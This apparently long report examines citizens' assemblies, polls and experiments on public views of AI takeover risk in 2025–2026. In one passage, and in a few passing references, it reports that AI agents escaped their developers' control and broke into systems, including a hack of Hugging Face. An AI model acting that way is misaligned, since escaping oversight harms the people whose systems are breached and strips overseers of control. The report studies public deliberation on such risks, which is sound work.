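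The members met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion and heard Marcel Salathé, the AI Center's co-director, explain the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament, from different parties, talked about regulation, data security and digital sovereignty. On the second day the members questioned Salathé and Olga Baranova of the technology association CH++, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they merged these into five issues and set objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and edited the wording together.

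The members finished with 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance. None of the proposals deals with AI escaping human control. The closest passage is in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' closing remarks. The members adopted the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" there and asked for limits on AI systems' capacity to decide for themselves.

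This is surprising because 63% of respondents to the organisers' own survey were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. If the 40 members resembled the respondents, about 25 of them arrived with this worry. According to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% of respondents chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy.

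Several things could explain why it disappeared. The organisers do not list loss of control among the subjects of the talks. They also asked for clear, operational objectives, which favours proposing a new federal office over addressing a danger that Switzerland could do little about alone. Or the members may have considered the danger and decided that other problems mattered more. Since nobody asked them about it directly, their silence is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

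The Swiss government had not promised to respond. The organisers offered the results as a basis for later political debate, and Salathé hoped to extend the assembly to the whole country.

### Balancing witnesses on a disputed risk

The Swiss organisers tried to stay neutral by having an outside association, Demoscan, design and lead the discussions. In a final questionnaire, members gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, and the facilitators 9.7 for taking opposing arguments into account. A programme could leave out takeover and still get high marks for neutrality, because members can judge the fairness of the speakers they hear but can't easily notice who wasn't invited.

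More than 40 experts took part in the Belgian panel. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers thought members were too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the selection of speakers for the last one to "re-balance" this. Over the course of the panel, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry fell from 3.5 to 2.8. This may be because they learned that some of their fears were unfounded, or because of the choice of speakers. Petit and Oleart are critics of EU citizens' panels in general, but it is reasonable to suspect that the speakers influenced the result when organisers changed the selection after hearing members' opinions. Even Petit and Oleart's list of missing experts, which ranges from trade unionists to data-rights campaigners, includes no one on loss of control.

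Takeover would be harder to balance than most subjects. If a witness who expects disaster and one who thinks it impossible got equal time, members might conclude that experts are evenly split. If organisers invited witnesses in proportion to expert opinion, they would first have to decide who counts as an expert, which is part of the dispute. It would probably be better for the opposing witnesses to write a joint statement beforehand, setting out what they agree on, where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. Members could then question them together, and call them back after writing a draft. The organisers should also publish how they chose each witness and who pays that witness. At an earlier EU panel, on virtual worlds, Petit and Oleart saw organisers show a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without saying that it was promotional.

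### Asking everyone: California and other exercises of 2026

California's government opened its consultation to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. It does not give the number of participants. One resident wanted the law to make companies "open up their black box". Governor Gavin Newsom's office said the results would help guide policy.

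Anyone could take part, as in Britain's "GM Nation?" debate, so the answers may reflect the opinions of those who cared most. California is still an unusually good place to ask about takeover, because several of the leading AI companies are based there and its legislature can regulate them and has begun to do so. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Lawmakers had therefore legislated on loss of control before the state asked all its residents for their priorities, and "safe use" is a much vaguer subject than loss of control.

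Other exercises were smaller, or open only to people with a connection to the subject. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day discussion among 99 interested parties. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* summarises their report, which includes proposals for the Scottish and British governments on skills, health data and democratic oversight. Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, held a five-week "AI Risk Inquiry" from October 2025, according to Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its subject was much closer to takeover, but its conclusions can't be taken as the public's because the participants were the group's own members, who had signed up and promised to study at home.

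The British petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, connects AI takeover with its call for an assembly. It cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years.

### Who could speak in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours in the main plenary, followed by one hour for companies, universities, civil society and others. Both groups could also apply to co-chair the thematic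 discussions, and citizens who belonged to neither could watch the livestream.

Five coalitions of campaign groups complained afterwards, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. They asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas and to confirm speakers' places in advance.

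Takeover came up at the meeting mainly through the first report of the UN's scientific panel, which warned about autonomous AI, but delegates spent much of their time on other topics. CADE lists the recurring themes as unequal access to AI, skills and infrastructure, human rights, children, and international cooperation. The campaigners wanted bans or moratoriums on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI that enables lethal force, among other uses, but did not mention superintelligence. Unequal access is an urgent problem for countries with little computing power, and they were justified in putting it first.

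At the opening of the UN Global Dialogue, António Guterres said that an experiment was under way on the world's societies "without a plan, and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*). He also said that every country now had a seat at the table (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). That helps the many small countries that had no place at the Bletchley summit, but giving a government a seat does not mean its citizens have consented.

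### Questions of value and questions of fact

An assembly can contribute most where a decision depends on what people want. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks:

- **Setting values and acceptable risk.** Assemblies do this well, because it needs reflection more than specialist knowledge.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** This needs experts who can work fast, sometimes with information that would be dangerous to share.
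- **Responding to an emergency.** An assembly is too slow to act, but it can help decide beforehand what officials may do.
- **Reviewing what officials did.** An assembly can judge afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

After the July hack of Hugging Face, for example, engineers had to find out how OpenAI's agents had escaped. An assembly could have decided in advance when a regulator may order a company to shut down its systems, and later examined whether the regulator had used that power properly.

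People's view of an acceptable risk of takeover depends partly on how likely they think takeover is, and experts disagree about that. The Belgian organisers left out technical questions, but a better way is to ask conditional ones. Members could say whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing control of AI in exchange for getting major medical advances ten years sooner, then 1 in 100, then 1 in 10. Their answers would give a threshold that policymakers could compare with experts' estimates. If most members refused anything above 1 in 1,000, the decision would be the same whether experts put the risk at 2% or 10%, because both are above the threshold.

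People struggle to tell small probabilities apart when the outcome is frightening, so organisers using this method would need to check whether members gave consistent answers. The size and timing of the benefits are also as uncertain as the risk. But the method gives laypeople a question about takeover that they are as qualified to answer as anyone else.

### A global assembly

An AI takeover would affect everyone, so a national assembly leaves out most of the people at risk. Campaigners have wanted a permanent global assembly for years. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were setting one up, but that it would begin with climate change.

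The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang think such an assembly could help slow the AI race. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race to a "stag hunt". Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. The stag stands for AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare for the lead a company or country gains by racing ahead.

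Suppose a share of the stag is worth *S* to each hunter, a hare is worth *H*, and a hunter who waits in vain gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that all the others stay, it pays to wait when

*p × S > H, or p > H/S.*

If the stag is worth four times as much as the hare, each hunter needs to be more than 25% sure that all the others will stay. If there are six others, and each has an independent 80% chance of staying, the chance that they all do is only 26%. Landemore and Tang conclude that the hunters need assurance more than coercion, and call for independent checks on what each company is doing and a witness whom all sides find credible. They argue that evaluators chosen by the companies can't be that witness, especially if they apply the companies' own risk thresholds, but that an assembly that represented humanity and was independent of both companies and governments might be.

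The stag hunt argument assumes that every government would rather cooperate than lead. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence and prefers to have the lead will not cooperate, however sure it is that others will. An assembly would also have trouble earning trust everywhere. Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, and the US government, which rejected "global governance" of AI in September, might not listen to the assembly. The assembly's most realistic contribution would be to set a public threshold for acceptable risk, so that the companies no longer set it alone.

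*World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a forum post about a planned world assembly, raises a different worry, that AI safety would not come up by default outside a few countries. It imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that put air pollution first and left climate change for later. Governments might have kept citing that verdict long after it was out of date. The Swiss assembly makes the worry more plausible, since the subject dropped out there even though most survey respondents had been concerned about it.

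Organisers can avoid this by putting takeover on the agenda themselves, but then they decide what matters instead of the members. Cambridge's city manager did much the same in 1976 when he gave his board a single question. Setting the agenda this way is fair if the organisers do it openly, invite witnesses who think the danger is imaginary, and leave members free to agree with those witnesses.

### Summits and mass deliberation

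A more modest plan is to involve citizens in meetings that governments already hold. Connected by Data held interviews and workshops on the idea in 2024, and The Living Library summarises the five options it proposed. One is for citizens to review AI summits and scientific reports. Connected by Data also provides the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

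The advantage is that the members would have a deadline and evidence to examine, such as the UN panel's findings. Burnham would also have time to convene a citizens' panel and receive its report well before the Manchester summit in November 2027, since the Belgian organisers posted their invitations in early January 2024 and had a final text by 21 April. A panel that met a few weeks before the summit, when officials had nearly finished the summit text, would have as little influence as the People's Panel did.

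Others want to use AI to consult far more people. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* argues that AI companies could use their best models to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question within a week, such as what AI should never be allowed to do. The Belgian panel used AI on a much smaller scale, to transcribe and summarise its discussions. The organisers were pleased because, although some laptop recordings were unusable, the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes when proper microphones were used. Petit and Oleart, who were in the room, call the transcription test unsuccessful.

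Even if the technology works, the company would choose the wording and use its own model to conduct the conversations, and it might use the same model to summarise people's views on restricting the company. Outside researchers would need access to the raw answers. Chatting with a model for a week also differs from arguing with a neighbour who disagrees. As with the forms in the GM debate, even a huge number of answers would not correct for the fact that people chose whether to reply.

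### When governments ignore the answer

Above all, the Belgian members asked the decision makers who received their report to do their share. "Our work was the first step, but the job is not finished," they wrote. Petit and Oleart think the government wanted citizens' participation on its agenda more than it wanted their ideas. They call this "citizenwashing", meaning that officials use a panel to make an existing policy look like the public's choice.

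A government may not adopt what a citizens' assembly proposes, as happened in France with climate policy. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10.

The British petition would make the recommendations binding. That would stop ministers from ignoring them, but it would give a few dozen unelected people, whom nobody could remove, authority over a whole country. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, objects that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many".

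Requiring a government to reply would be easier to justify. Before an assembly meets, the government could promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, give reasons for any it rejects, and put the most important ones to a vote in parliament. For an assembly on AI takeover, the government would also have to delay a related decision until the assembly reported, as Cambridge did in 1976. The decision could be whether to support a moratorium or what conditions to set for licensing a frontier model.

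## What public debate does to opinion and policy: the evidence

Critics of public debate about AI takeover predict that talk of extinction will distract from present harms, leave listeners disbelieving or fatalistic, or divide them by party. Supporters predict that it will build pressure for regulation. Researchers and pollsters have tested some of these predictions, mostly on Americans and with many more polls than experiments.

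### Extinction headlines and present harms

The best evidence on distraction comes from three survey experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

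If extinction headlines distract people, ratings of present harms should fall after people read them.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings | Scale | First test | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

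*Statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests.

The fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms is the only result that suggests distraction. It was just short of significance after the correction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on a larger sample. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, 69 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four apparent effects, so the most trustworthy results are those that remain significant after the correction and appear twice. Only the rise in the first row meets both conditions, and it was weaker when participants used a ten-point scale.

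Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In a summary by the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, while critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology but did not draw them at random from the population. All participants answered in 2024, two years before the break-ins by AI agents and the warnings that followed.

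A more serious problem is that participants rated each risk separately. Distraction is a claim about limited attention, but separate ratings let participants score every risk highly without choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks and to say whether they supported AI policies or would sign a petition. Those answers would be a better test, but the main text of the article doesn't include them.

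Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of attitudes to EU rules, found that people who feared that AI might become uncontrollable also tended to worry more about misinformation. This is only a correlation, and anxious people may worry about everything, but one would expect the opposite if the two fears competed.

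None of this tests whether talk of extinction distracts ministers, journalists and funders, who have more influence over policy than the average survey participant. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about AI risk, including extinction, narrow the policies that governments consider. They analysed one text each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen, and an institute that studies the harm AI does now. A close reading can show what each text recommends, but not whether any government considered fewer options as a result.

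### Warnings, disbelief and fatalism

In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk about the book at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave to the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

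On average, these people put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards, assuming nobody did much to restrain the companies. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

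If warnings usually produced disbelief, more than six people should have lowered their estimates. But this audience was unusual. Its estimate before Soares spoke was ten times the median of 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of his arguments from that of sitting in a sympathetic crowd. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week.

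Whether people believe a warning about AI depends partly on who gives it. In its first round of message tests in 2026, the research firm Engagious (2026) tried the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in late September 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies.

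In the same message tests, respondents backed all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This casts doubt on a common belief among campaigners that people must fear catastrophe before they will support regulation. Quinnipiac's pollsters similarly found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Warnings can add little to support that is already so high, though they might still affect how much people care about the policy.

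Fatalism is harder to measure. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with its Statement on Superintelligence, most respondents wanted strict regulation, but a majority also expected developers to build superhuman AI. So people can expect superhuman AI and still want to restrain it. However, the institute campaigns for such restraint, and a fatalist could still tell a pollster that they favor regulation while believing it won't work.

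Whether people act is a better test. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the threat relates to their own lives. They found that more personal harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health, raised more concern. The extinction messages seem to have failed to engage people, which is different from convincing them that nothing can be done. An experiment could distinguish between the two by following people for some months after a warning and recording whether they wrote to a representative or joined a group.

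### Party differences before and after September 2026

In 2023, fear of AI hardly differed by party. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters reported in The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In October 2025, researchers at Clearer Thinking still found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on Americans' overall concern about AI.

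Liberals and conservatives have since diverged in how much they worry about extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. This doesn't fit the simplest account of party cues, in which Republicans follow Donald Trump in dismissing the risk. Liberals may have become more suspicious of the AI industry because he supported it, but the trend alone cannot show that.

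The 2026 polls that compared Democrats with Republicans each asked a different question. In March, YouGov asked about the danger that any technology would end the human race. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published results on how risky people thought AI was for society. The next three polls came after Trump called AI takeover a hoax on 14 September. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, began on 15 September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers 18 to 21 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll for which the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September.

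| When | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |
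| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Differences in question wording could account for much of the change in the last column, so it does not establish that Trump's remark split the country. Almost everyone in the July survey thought AI at least somewhat risky, which left little room for a difference between the parties. "Very serious" is a stricter test that separates the alarmed from the mildly uneasy. The parties had also differed by nine points in March, months before the quarrel.

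Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. For random samples of *n*<sub>1</sub> Democrats and *n*<sub>2</sub> Republicans, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is

*margin = 1.96 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub>).*

If about 400 members of each party answered the survey of 15 and 16 September, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 6 points, so a 7-point gap is only just statistically significant. The gaps of more than 20 points later that month are much too large to be due to chance.

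Republicans had not simply adopted the president's view of AI, either. In the survey that began the day after the hoax remark, 77% of them approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% were unsure. Labow also reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. The parties therefore disagreed about speed and seriousness but agreed on the goal closest to preventing a takeover. That goal is easy to share, though, since few people would tell an interviewer they opposed it.

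Neither party has won the public's trust on AI, and which one appears to lead depends on how pollsters ask. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead of Republicans by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party, 39% did, and only two points separated the parties. Voters who trust neither party have less reason to adopt either one's opinions, but they could begin to once a party becomes identified with the issue.

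None of these polls tested whether Trump's words changed anyone's mind. That would require showing his words to a randomly chosen group, showing another group nothing, and comparing the two. The message test in which liberals and conservatives reacted differently to warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei comes closest, but they are company heads, not party leaders.

### Widespread worry, low priority

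When pollsters ask whether AI might endanger humanity, large majorities say it might. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll described in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Both polls came out in September, when the warnings were in the news.

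Few voters treat AI as a top issue, even among those who think it is likely to cause extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% chose it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample, or more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, left AI out of their top two.

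Timing may explain part of the fall from 73% to 27%, since the 73% figure dates from after the September warnings. But the 27% and the 6% come from the same people in the same week, so only the question can explain that gap. Jain's title is too strong, because people may care about an issue that is not one of their top two. Some might also expect extinction in a century but worry more about paying the rent now.

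Comparison with other dangers has a similar effect. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. It then asked about other possible causes of extinction, and at least four worried more people than AI did. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers from AI concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so. Someone who reads only the 73% figure could easily think that most Americans fear a takeover, when many of them may be thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

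The wording of poll questions also affects what people say they want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. A poll that offered only "stop" and "carry on" could produce very different results.

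The September warnings seem to have barely changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again in September, after the summer's hacks and three weeks of talk about extinction, the figure was 53%.

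### The November 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November were the first big test of whether AI takeover had become a priority for voters. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), the Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, while about three in ten named the state of democracy. At most about three in ten named any other issue.

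AI still mattered in the campaign, mainly because of the data centres that run it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes opposition to data centres as a factor in key races as Democrats won control of Congress. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, and 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot. All but one went against the data centres, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). For example, Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks.

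Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 votes, but that exaggerates national opposition, because a town is most likely to hold such a vote when its residents already object to a data centre. The votes were also not about takeover. People oppose data centres because of electricity prices, water, noise and land, and a voter who had never heard of superintelligence could support every measure. A few voters may also have been worried about takeover, but we can't tell from the results.

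The results of the industry's own election spending are weak evidence too. Its super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, backed candidates who opposed strict AI regulation. Most of the Republicans they supported lost, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, an opposing group, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans did badly overall that night, and many of these candidates would probably have lost whether or not the industry backed them. A fairer test would compare them with similar Republicans whom the super PACs didn't support.

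### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Parliaments publish what their members say, which makes it easier to check whether leaders' warnings have led legislators to discuss AI more. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Speeches on AI rose from 1.06% of all substantive speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

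Their study is about work, not AI takeover. They first searched for a broad list of words in many languages, including terms for automation and algorithms, so the 1.70% includes some speeches about ordinary factory machinery. They then used a language model to pick out speeches that connected AI with jobs, skills, wages or the workplace. Its decisions matched a human reader's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

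The share of AI speeches connected with work grew from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows where the growth came from.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| AI and other subjects | 0.87% | 1.13% |
| All AI | 1.06% | 1.70% |

About 60% of the increase was therefore about work. The second row covers takeover along with deepfakes, defence, health care and everything else, and nobody has counted how much of it is about takeover. The figures are weak evidence against the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Legislators talked about AI's effects on work about three times as often in early 2026 as in 2023, when leaders began to warn about extinction, but they might have talked about work even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

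Chueri and Törnberg found that parties divide clearly over how they describe AI at work. Radical-left parties called it a threat in around nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear position. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. Parties in government were somewhat more favourable to AI than parties in opposition. Takeover might divide legislators along the same lines if they treated it as one more complaint about AI. The House of Lords debates of January 2026, in which members of more than one party wanted a moratorium, suggest that this division is avoidable, but the Lords is an upper house and the study covers only lower houses.

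It also ends before the July hack, the September warnings and Andy Burnham's statement in November. Chueri and Törnberg point out that speeches are not laws. A count of speeches can show that legislators noticed a subject, but not that they acted on it.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The verdicts below apply mainly to the United States, where most of the evidence comes from.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
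|---|---|---|
| Reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms | Refuted for brief exposure | The one sign of it, in experiments with 10,800 people, did not recur |
| Talk of extinction distracts politicians and the press | Untested | No study measures their attention directly |
| Warnings make people take the risk more seriously | Supported in the short term | Headlines and a public talk both raised estimates |
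| Warnings increase support for regulation | Untested | Support was already high, even among people who did not fear catastrophe |
| Warnings cause fatalism | Untested | Many people expect superhuman AI and still want limits |
| Views of AI risk differ by party | Supported for speed and seriousness, refuted for human control | Polls of September 2026 |
| Trump's remarks caused the difference | Untested | No experiment on party cues, and the questions changed between polls |
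| Fear of extinction makes AI a top issue for voters | Refuted as of June 2026 | 27% thought extinction likely, and 6% put AI in their top two issues |
| Anger about AI can influence votes | Supported for data centres | 40 of 41 local measures went against them |
| Parliaments discuss takeover more than they did in 2023 | Untested | The large study of speeches counted AI and work |
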